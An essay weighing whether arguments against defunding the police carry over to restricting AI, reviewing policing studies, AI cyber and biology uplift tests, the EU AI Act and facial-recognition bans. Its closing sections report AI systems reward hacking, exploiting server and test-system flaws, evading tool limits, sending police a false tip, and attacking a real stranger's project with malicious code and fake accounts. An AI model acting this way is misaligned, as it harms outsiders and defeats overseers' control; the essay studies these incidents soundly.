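### What additional officers do

The ABC analysis found no relationship between police spending and crime from year to year in the United States between 1985 and 2020. *Current Affairs* also argues that adding police doesn't significantly reduce crime. But comparing trends in spending and crime can't settle whether police reduce crime, because cities often hire more police when crime rises. If the new officers then reduce crime, the two effects can cancel out and leave no visible relationship.

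Economists try to avoid this problem by looking for changes in police numbers that don't depend on a city's own crime rate. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues did this in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (2022), using data on 242 large cities from 1981 to 2018. They used federal hiring grants, whose timing they treat as close to random after allowing for other differences between cities. They also used a second method to deal with random errors in the official counts of officers, because such errors make a real effect look smaller than it is. The FBI and the Census Bureau count officers separately, so the researchers could use one count to correct for errors in the other.

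The two methods produced similar estimates. Each additional officer prevented between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides a year, or one for every 10 to 17 officers. Each also prevented 18 to 24 index crimes, an FBI category that ranges from murder to car theft. Arrests for index crimes also fell, by about 1 to 1.6 per additional officer. This suggests that the officers reduced serious crime mainly by deterring people, not by arresting a greater number of offenders. Larger forces did not solve a greater share of homicides.

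Black residents gained the most from additional officers but were also harmed more by them. Relative to population, the fall in homicides was twice as large for Black victims as for white ones. Each additional officer also led to 7 to 22 more arrests a year for minor offenses such as disorderly conduct and drug possession. For drug possession and liquor violations, the increase per person was 2.5 to 3 times larger among Black residents. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that hiring enough officers to prevent one homicide would also lead to 7 to 10 incidents of police using force, 4 or 5 of them involving a Black civilian.

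By a rough calculation, hiring more officers is worthwhile unless the average additional minor arrest does more than about $25,000 to $36,000 of harm. The 10 to 17 officers needed to prevent one homicide a year cost between $1.6 million and $2.7 million and make about 120 to 220 additional minor arrests, while economists usually value a life at $7 million or more. An arrest that makes someone lose their job could easily do that much harm, but I doubt that the average one does. Including the use of force would make hiring look worse, and including the other crimes that the officers prevent would make it look better.

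A city might also be able to keep its officers and avoid many of the arrests. Chalfin and colleagues suggest decriminalizing possession of small amounts of drugs, and note that officers respond readily to instructions from their managers.

Polls suggest that most Black Americans didn't want fewer police. deBoer, in *"Defund the Police" Failed Because We Have No History*, cites Pew surveys in which the share of Black respondents who wanted local police spending to stay the same or grow rose from 55% in June 2020 to 76% in September 2021. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Current Affairs* cites a survey of Los Angeles residents of all races in which majorities at least somewhat supported moving money from the police to social services in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

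The 2009 economic stimulus gave researchers something closer to an experiment. It included $1 billion for hiring police. The Justice Department scored each police department's application, then funded 99% of those above their cutoff and none of those below. In *More COPS, Less Crime*, Mello (2018) followed 4,327 cities and towns on both sides of the cutoff from 2004 to 2014. Police numbers rose by about 3.2% in the cities above the cutoff, relative to those below it, and the cost of crime to victims fell by about 3.5%. The clearest effects were on robbery, larceny and car theft. Mello estimated that each added officer prevented 0.11 murders, which is close to the estimate by Chalfin and colleagues but very imprecise.

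Each additional officer cost the program about $185,000 a year and saved victims about $352,000, but the program failed a cost-benefit test under more conservative assumptions. The effect on crime was greatest in cities where unemployment had risen most. Mello thinks these cities may have had too few officers to begin with. If so, a cut would do more harm there than in a city with plenty of police.

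By contrast, the Heritage Foundation's earlier study of the same grant program, *Do Community Oriented Policing Services Grants Affect Violent Crime Rates?*, found that hiring grants had no measurable effect on violent crime. Heritage argued that cities were using the grants to replace their own spending. The economists William Evans and Emily Owens later estimated that local forces grew by 0.7 officers for each officer the grants paid for, so cities replaced some of their own spending but used most of the money to expand the police. Evans and Owens also found that robberies, assaults, burglaries and car thefts fell.

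Most of this research is about adding officers, and removing them might not have the opposite effect. If it does, a city that dismissed 100 patrol officers could expect 6 to 10 more homicides and 700 to 2,200 fewer minor arrests a year. The 150 posts that Austin abolished were vacant, so abolishing them did not reduce the number of officers on patrol.

Chalfin and colleagues also hold total city spending constant, so they compare an officer with whatever cities have usually bought instead. A city that spent the money unusually well could do better than their figures suggest. They mention street lighting, the restoration of vacant lots, summer jobs and cognitive behavioral therapy, all of which have reduced crime in good studies, though social programs are often hard to expand. They say it is still unclear whether communities should move money from police to such programs, because nobody has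 tried it on a large scale.

### Sending someone other than the police

American police spend much of their time on calls about people who are mentally ill, drunk or homeless. A city can send other people to these calls without changing how it responds to shootings. In June 2020, Denver began sending a van with a mental health clinician and a paramedic to some of these calls. The program, called STAR, ran on weekdays from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. in eight of the city's 36 police precincts. Dispatchers sent the van only if there was no sign of weapons, threats or violence. In six months the teams handled 748 incidents and never had to call the police for help.

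*A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises* (Dee and Pyne, 2022) compared these precincts with the rest of Denver before and after the program began. Recorded offenses of the types the program targeted, such as trespassing and disorderly conduct, fell by 34%. The study detected no change in serious crime, although critics had warned that sending fewer police would embolden criminals.

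Part of this drop came from a change in record-keeping. A police officer who finds a man using drugs may record an offense, whereas a paramedic just treats him. Dee and Pyne estimate that STAR led to 1,376 fewer recorded offenses. Before the program, 748 incidents of this kind would have produced about 1,047 recorded offenses, so a change in recording could account for at most about three quarters of the drop. The rest suggests that less crime took place. Recorded offenses also fell during the hours when the van wasn't running, perhaps because people who had received help caused less trouble later. Even when only the record changed, fewer people in a crisis ended up with an arrest or a citation.

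The pilot cost $208,141, or $151 for each offense it prevented or kept from being recorded. The justice system spends about $646 to process a minor offense.

A more recent study by Stuart and colleagues looked at Urban Alchemy, a nonprofit that stations small unarmed teams at busy intersections in and around San Francisco's Tenderloin, a poor district with a lot of drug dealing. Nearly all the workers have been in prison. They clean the sidewalks, calm arguments, reverse overdoses and direct people to shelters, but don't answer emergency calls. The researchers compared 41 intersections with teams to 583 without, and estimated that the teams reduced total reported crime by about 20%, with no change in property crime.

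These results are less certain than Denver's. When the researchers left out neighboring intersections, to check whether crime had just moved nearby, the estimated daytime reduction shrank from 1.81 incidents a month per intersection to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. A second comparison, between day and night, held up. The program is also expensive. Its budget was $20.5 million, and it prevented roughly 890 low-level crimes a year. If the budget is for one year, each prevented crime cost about $23,000, though the program also employs people who would struggle to find work elsewhere.

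Neither study tested defunding. Denver's police still handled the dangerous calls, and San Francisco's police didn't change their patrols around the Urban Alchemy teams, which Stuart and colleagues describe as a complement to policing. The studies show that civilians can do some of this work well, but not what would happen if a city paid for them by dismissing patrol officers.

Matthew Yglesias, who called defunding a bad idea in *Slow Boring*, supports crisis teams but points out that they wouldn't have saved George Floyd, who wasn't having a mental health crisis. A shop worker had called the police about a counterfeit $20 bill, and one of the officers who came killed Floyd.

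### Whether smaller forces do less harm

Yglesias found no relationship between the number of officers per resident in American cities and the number of people police killed per resident from 2013 to 2019. If larger forces did kill more people, a cut might save lives even if crime rose. Washington, D.C., had by far the largest force for its population but a middling rate of killings. Police in St. Louis killed people at a much higher rate than any other department, though the city didn't have an unusually large force. Yglesias concludes that an unaccountable department would still be unaccountable after a 10% budget cut.

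This comparison has the same weakness as the one between spending and crime. Violent cities may hire more police and also have more armed confrontations, and Yglesias doesn't separate the effect of a city's violence from the effect of its police numbers. He also counts only deaths. Chalfin and colleagues' figures suggest that additional officers lead to more minor arrests and, through them, more use of force. So a smaller force would probably mean fewer unpleasant encounters with police, though there is no good evidence that it would mean fewer killings.

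Yglesias thinks cities should make it easier to fire bad officers and pay more to attract better ones. One of his examples is Camden, New Jersey, which disbanded its entire police department in 2013 and built a new one. Supporters of abolition sometimes cite Camden too, but the city replaced its police with a larger force. By late 2020, Camden had the third-highest number of officers per resident among more than 1,500 cities with over 25,000 people. We can't tell from a single city whether the results came from the new staff, the new rules or the additional officers.

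Federal investigations, in which the Justice Department looks for a pattern of unlawful conduct in a police department and can then require changes, are a broader test of reform. *Policing the Police* (2020), by the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, found that homicides and total crime usually fell after these investigations. The exceptions were five cities, including Chicago and Baltimore, where the investigation followed a notorious death or shooting at the hands of police. Devi and Fryer estimate that these five investigations led to almost 900 additional homicides in two years. They think the most likely reason is that officers abruptly did less. In Chicago, the number of encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in a month. It's hard to separate the effect of an investigation from that of the public anger that came before it, but the result suggests that reform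 can also lead to more deaths.

Campbell, who studied a 2011 federal investigation of Seattle's police, notes that researchers know more officers reduce crime but know relatively little about which police activities a city can safely give up.

Abolitionists reject homicide and burglary rates as the measure of safety. *Current Affairs* quotes the activists Mariame Kaba and Andrea Ritchie, who argue that people are safe when they have good relationships and the resources they need to survive. Someone who can't pay the rent isn't safe in this sense, even if burglaries are rare. *Current Affairs* also argues for counting the harms that police do lawfully, such as jailing people, seizing their property and giving them criminal records that keep them out of work. It notes that police killed 1,189 people in 2021 and 1,367 in 2024, after years of reforms and mostly rising budgets.

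Lawful policing can also do harm, which most studies of crime leave out. A minor arrest may do more damage than the offense, even if the police carry it out properly. But a broader measure of safety that includes this harm still has to count murders, and an increase in murders would hurt Black residents disproportionately. The broader measure supports moving money from the police to other services only if those services do enough good to make up for any increase in murders. The rise in police killings shows that reform hasn't solved the problem, but not that smaller budgets would.

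The evidence supports part of the case against defunding. A city that dismisses many patrol officers without an effective replacement will probably have more murders, which is a good reason to oppose that kind of defunding. This reason doesn't apply to a city that abolishes vacant posts, moves its crime lab to another department, or sends a paramedic instead of an officer to a man who is drunk. People who use the comparison to argue against a limit on AI therefore need to explain why that limit is like losing patrol officers, and what, if anything, would replace the AI development it stops.

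## Can harmful uses of AI be banned while development continues?

People who compare restricting AI to defunding the police usually want governments to punish those who misuse AI and leave its development alone. Much of the law already works this way. Cheating pensioners out of their savings by email is fraud whether the cheat or a chatbot writes the emails, so prosecutors don't need a new law about chatbots. It is less clear that this approach could cope with an AI-assisted epidemic or a hacker whom no court can reach.

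### The case for banning uses

In early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company wouldn't let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some commentators compared AI to nuclear weapons, which no government would leave under a private company's control. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) rejected the comparison. He argued that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialization, which changed the whole economy. Industrialization also made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, and free societies banned or regulated the particular weapons rather than putting every factory under government control.

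Patel would treat AI the same way, banning specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, that would be just as unacceptable without AI. He would also bar the government from using AI for mass surveillance. He opposes broader regulation partly because he expects officials to abuse it. He also expects many companies to have the technology, and predicts that within 12 months almost anyone will be able to train models as good as the best of early 2026. If only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, he would no longer want the technology to stay in private hands.

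The history of weapons control only partly supports Patel. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, but countries went on making them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned production and storage as well. Governments also control enriched uranium long before it can be used in a bomb. These rules go further than a ban on use, but they leave most of the chemical industry alone because nerve gas plants differ from fertilizer plants.

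The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, thinks AI models are increasingly getting better at cyberattacks as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Limiting hacking ability could therefore limit AI progress in general. This makes banning harmful uses more attractive to anyone who wants development to continue, but it also means continued development will keep giving criminals better tools.

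*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), gives a more detailed argument for regulating use. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. He collects personal details from social media, chooses his targets, and asks a model to write each of them a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish his request from a marketer's, because the request doesn't reveal his plan. The developer must therefore either deny honest marketers a useful tool or let criminals use it too.

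Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most of the protection has to come after the model has produced its output. Email filters can catch phishing messages, browsers can block fake websites, and companies can train their staff. Against biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and screen orders for them. None of this requires catching the criminal. These measures are more like better locks than like disciplining bad police officers, so the comparison with the police leaves out a large part of the best case for not restricting AI development.

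They also object in principle to limits on development. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. In their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that limits on what AI companies may release punish toolmakers and honest users for what criminals do. They recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

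Their position still allows much regulation. They accept transparency rules for developers, and they credit regulators with helping to make self-driving cars safer. The threat of losing a license put pressure on every company, and Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its license. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that they don't argue against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

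*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, disputes the view that AI is a normal technology. It argues that although AI's effects arrive gradually, this doesn't show that AI will resemble earlier technologies. The essay still agrees with much of the policy favored by people who hold that view, because it says slowing the West's defenses while its adversaries improved their attacks would be dangerous.

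A more practical objection is that better hacking tools may help attackers more than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI generally helps defenders, who can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them first. But Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks AI currently helps attackers more, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. If Chismon is right, security will improve too slowly, and stopping attacks will depend more on punishing attackers.

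### What punishment requires

Punishment works as a defense only if someone detects the abuse, traces it to a person and can bring that person to court. The harm also has to be small enough for society to deal with it afterwards.

The chances of detection, attribution and prosecution multiply. Suppose that the authorities notice half of all frauds, trace half of those to someone, and can prosecute half of the people they identify. A fraudster then has a one-in-eight chance of punishment:

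1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

Suppose the authorities identify one in four people who use AI for fraud and prosecute half of those they identify, so a fraudster has a one in eight chance of being punished. If the fraud brings in $10,000, the penalty has to exceed $80,000 for him to lose money on average. If most culprits live abroad and the authorities can prosecute only one in ten of those they identify, his chance of punishment falls to one in 40 and the necessary penalty rises to $400,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how weak enforcement at one stage can make a strict ban ineffective. No penalty will deter someone who expects to die while carrying out an attack.

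In principle, police misconduct meets these conditions well. An officer has a name, a badge number and a record of his shifts, and he is within the courts' jurisdiction. A city can dismiss him and take back his gun. Enforcement is weaker in practice. The Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident", and the public learned otherwise from a teenager's phone video. A court later sentenced Derek Chauvin to more than 22 years in prison, but prosecutors charge few of the officers who kill people. The obstacles are mostly laws and union contracts, which a government can change, and the silence of colleagues, which body cameras help to overcome.

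Some of the obstacles to banning harmful uses of AI are technical. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the company can look for suspicious requests, close accounts and pass evidence to the police. It can't do any of this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. The developer also can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

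Published models are also close behind the best ones. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Developers can try to remove dangerous abilities before publishing a model, for example by leaving hazardous data out of a biological model's training. AISI found that this worked, but people might be able to undo it with further training.

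Criminals already take advantage of weak attribution. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, and blamed hacking software used with either cheap open models or closed models accessed through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller hides the real customer from the developer, and an open model has no customer records. Sometimes there may be no human culprit, as when AI agents in an AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

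The argument against limits on development depends most on the size of the harm. A deepfake can ruin someone's life, but a court can order its removal, award damages and jail the person who made it. If someone started a pandemic, even a certain conviction would not undo the deaths. The best reply to Patel from supporters of development restrictions is that a law enforced after the harm can't protect anyone from the first catastrophe.

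Supporters of use restrictions can answer that the law can apply before an attack happens. It can punish attempts, preparation and possession of dangerous materials, and it can require suppliers to check orders before shipping them. An attacker still has to carry out a series of steps in the physical world, and each is a chance to stop him without limiting AI. How well this works depends on how many of those steps AI makes easy.

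### How much AI adds to misuse

The largest public experiment on AI and laboratory skills gives some support to people who oppose restricting the technology itself. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work for up to eight weeks on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI.

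The experiment's main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the study, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

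So few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case. Someone with scientific training might get much more out of a model than a beginner who can't recognize its mistakes, and the participants mostly used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

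The experiment also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do. If the practical work is still the main obstacle, governments can make it even harder by screening orders and controlling dangerous materials, without restricting AI development. But they would need to repeat experiments like this one often to know whether the practical work is still the main obstacle.

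Hacking involves much less practical work, and AI has improved at it very quickly. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and securing. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

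In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, at a median cost of $429. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

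A real company would be a harder target in some ways. In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, the network was small, and the models had a single narrow goal. A mistake in the setup also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which we would need to know to predict misuse.

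AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test is a guide to what might happen if someone stole such a model or published one like it, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would catch up with it between about March and June 2027. This projection is rough, and AISI cautions that we can't infer from the earlier gap whether open models will match the larger jumps of 2026.

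So far, criminals seem to be using AI to do familiar things faster and with less effort. The NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 used no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, thinks the danger is that attackers can now find old, neglected weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). That favors the kind of protection Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since system owners could already have fixed most of these weaknesses. It also suggests that punishment alone won't be enough, because the police can't investigate every attack when attacks become this easy.

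### Rules that combine both approaches

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and also puts duties on developers. The bans apply no matter who built the system. They include social scoring, which means judging people by their behavior and then treating them badly in unrelated matters. They also include collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet for recognition databases, and using software to infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

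The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to document how their models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties apply whether or not anyone has misused the model, but a company that fulfills them can keep building more capable ones.

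This division makes sense because regulators can only punish those they can find. The prohibited practices are mostly things that employers, public authorities and companies do, and regulators can find and fine these organizations. A terrorist or an anonymous hacker is much harder to reach, so it helps to make the developer, which regulators can also find and fine, partly responsible. The Act has large gaps, though. For example, it doesn't cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

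Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept the transparency duties but not the whole approach. They warn against making developers responsible for uses they can't foresee. They also criticize laws that label whole areas, such as hiring or insurance, as high-risk, and the Act does this. Software that reads scanned application forms is much less dangerous than software that rejects applicants, even though both are part of hiring.

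Anthropic combined the approaches differently in April 2026, when it decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. According to AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier AISI test, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network, and succeeded in three of ten attempts. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability* reports that OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts.

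A company can restrict the release of one model while it builds better ones, as Anthropic did. This goes further than banning harmful uses, because it keeps the tool from millions of people who haven't done anything wrong. The reason for doing so is to give defenders a head start, like giving the police new equipment before criminals can buy it. It helps only if defenders use the time well.

The head start was short. Within about a month, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic itself publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In their follow-up essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government offices also need help finding their weaknesses.

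Software companies seem to have used the time. By September they were fixing weaknesses at record rates, and in October the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most internet servers, fixed more than a thousand. It's unclear how much of this was due to Glasswing, since other companies' models can find weaknesses too. Customers also have to install the fixed versions, and many are slow to do so.

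### Police facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. Bans on police use of it are a rare case of a policy that restricts both a use of AI and a power of the police. In 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using the technology. Boston and Portland later passed similar restrictions, according to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). By July 2023 more than 20 cities and states had banned or restricted it, though some had reversed their decisions, according to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023).

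Robert Williams, a Black man from Michigan, spent 30 hours in custody after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to blurry video of a thief in a Detroit store. These systems have tended to make more mistakes with women and people of color than with white men. But officers chose to arrest Williams based on a poor match, so a rule about what officers may do with a match could have prevented his arrest without a ban.

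Several states have responded to the misuse of facial recognition as reformers respond to police abuse, with rules instead of a ban. They forbid the police to arrest someone because of a match alone and require independent evidence. Washington and Colorado require testing or public reporting before an agency can use the technology.

Prospect gives the argument for a complete ban. If the police mostly watch poor neighborhoods, more accurate software will help them do so more effectively, and residents will be worse off even if the software never makes a mistake. A similar structural account of harm led activists to demand smaller police budgets. People who hold this view think better software prolongs an unjust system. Reformers reply that the police will buy the software anyway, so careful designers should make it less harmful.

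It is easier to give up a tool that doesn't work. Los Angeles dropped two programs for predicting crime after audits and public criticism. Chicago stopped using a list of people it considered likely to be involved in violence, after evaluations found little evidence that the list reduced crime. Facial recognition is a harder case because it sometimes identifies the right person.

Governments can reverse a use ban quickly. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it in violent crime investigations in July 2022, during a rise in homicides. Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with a set of conditions within about a year. These governments could allow its use again because the technology had kept developing elsewhere and was still for sale.

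Researchers know little about whether the bans changed crime rates or prevented wrongful arrests, but some police officers got around them. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other police forces to run searches that their own cities prohibited. Police departments should be among the easiest users to regulate, since they work for the government that passed the ban. If they can avoid a ban by asking a neighboring force for help, enforcing one against anonymous users of an open model will be even harder.

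Use bans may still be the best available defense against surveillance. Patel estimates that using AI to analyze images from all 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold every year. A government could do this with an open model well behind the best ones, so it wouldn't need the cooperation of Anthropic or any other leading developer. A pause on more capable models wouldn't prevent it, because existing models can already describe what a camera records.

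## What if the harm does not come from a few bad users?

People who compare restricting AI to defunding the police usually liken the abusive officer to a user of AI, such as a fraudster who writes his emails with a chatbot. The comparison fits poorly because an officer works for the force that the protesters wanted to cut, but the fraudster doesn't work for the company that made the chatbot. The company or the AI system could be compared to the abusive officer instead, and each choice leads to a different remedy.

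### Three candidates for the abusive officer

In policing, the closest counterpart to someone who misuses AI is an outsider who phones in a false report of a hostage-taking so that armed police will storm an enemy's house. A city would prosecute the caller and teach its dispatchers to recognize such calls. Cutting the police budget would be an absurd response. If all the harm from AI came from people like this, prosecution would be the natural remedy and the argument against limiting development would be strong, although people who use open models anonymously are hard to catch.

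An AI company is more like a police department than an officer. It hires people, writes their rules and decides how much to spend on preventing accidents. It can abuse this position by releasing a system it knows is unsafe, or by keeping quiet when something goes wrong. The remedy is to regulate companies through inspections, licenses and compulsory accident reports. At present American companies decide much of what they disclose, though few people would want a police department to choose which of its shootings to report. After OpenAI's systems broke into another company's computers in July 2026, OpenAI published a long account and let outside researchers examine the records, but as Platformer pointed out, no law required it to make so much public.

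The AI system itself is the closest match to a police officer. It works inside the institution, has an assigned job and some powers, and can exceed its orders. A court can't fine or imprison it as it could an officer, but its developer can retrain, monitor, isolate or withdraw it. If those measures fail too often, the remaining remedy is to limit what companies build.

### Two accounts of police abuse

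People also disagree about who or what is responsible for police violence. A few days after George Floyd's death, Robert O'Brien, then President Trump's national security adviser, denied on television that American police had a systemic racism problem. He praised nearly all officers and wanted departments to root out the few bad apples.

Mariame Kaba and Andrea Ritchie argue in their 2022 book *No More Police* that the harm comes from policing itself. "Policing has never been about preventing violence," they write, in a passage quoted in Everything is Horrible's *We Need to Defund the Police to Fight Fascism*. They think its purpose has always been to control certain groups of people, by violence if necessary, for the benefit of a capitalist economy. If they are right, an officer who harasses peaceful protesters is doing his job, and no reform of the job will stop him. One reader of the essay,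 a police officer for 25 years, commented that the problem was "the entire diseased orchard" rather than bad apples.

On a milder structural account, most officers may join to protect people, but union contracts and the silence of colleagues shield the bad ones. A department like this could dismiss its worst officers and still have the same problem a few years later. That is a reason to change how the institution works, but not necessarily to abolish it.

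Complaint records give some support to both sides. According to the Citizens Police Data Project, Chicago officers with ten or more complaints made up about 10% of the force and received about 30% of the complaints. The other 90% of the force received about 70 of every 100 complaints. If Chicago had replaced all the high-complaint officers with officers who received complaints at the same rate as the rest of the force, the replacements would have received about 8, and the total would have fallen from 100 to about 78.

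A real department would achieve less, because it would have to identify these officers in advance. Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan simulated this with Chicago data in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated by Incapacitating a Few "Bad Apples"?* (2021). Replacing the 10% of officers who looked riskiest would have reduced misconduct by only a few percent over ten years. Complaints are an imperfect measure, though, since many victims never complain and officers in violent districts probably attract more complaints.

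The comparison with AI depends on the assumption that a few bad officers cause police abuse, because disciplining them will remove only part of the abuse if the rest comes from a department's normal incentives. Anyone who uses the comparison to argue against limits on AI must likewise assume that a minority of users cause the harm. This fairly describes fraud and deepfakes, but not misalignment, which can do harm even if everyone means well.

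### How an AI system can do harm that nobody intended

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behavior rule by rule. In one stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the system attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. The score is only a substitute for what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the well-known example of a system that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

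More capable systems find more elaborate shortcuts. OpenAI also describes an agent (an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own) whose task was to recreate a piece of software. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing system, used it to reach the original software, copied that into its answer, and received a high score.

Reward hacking is one form of misalignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits it has been given. People who expect a catastrophe from AI imagine a system that has the same fault as the boat but can outwit its supervisors. Such a system would pursue a goal slightly different from the one they intended, and might stop them from correcting it because a correction would interfere with that goal.

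A milder case shows why bans on misuse don't cover this kind of harm. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* listed actions that Claude models had taken on real websites, some belonging to government agencies, without anyone intending it. The models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on their own web-browsing tool.

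*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." A person who made up such a tip could face prosecution. Here nobody had meant to mislead the police, so a law against false tips would not have deterred anyone. A government could still hold Anthropic responsible, but it would then be regulating the company rather than its users.

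### The Mythos 5 and Hugging Face cases

Two other cases from 2026 were more serious. In July, the UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. Its *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, in 10 of which a model acted against real people or organizations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, which did 43 of the runs. That leaves one in the other 79. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

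In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the stranger as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. The researchers replayed the episode on a simulated internet and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the stranger was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. They then added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

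Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning, because its bad arguments all favored continuing. For example, it often took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

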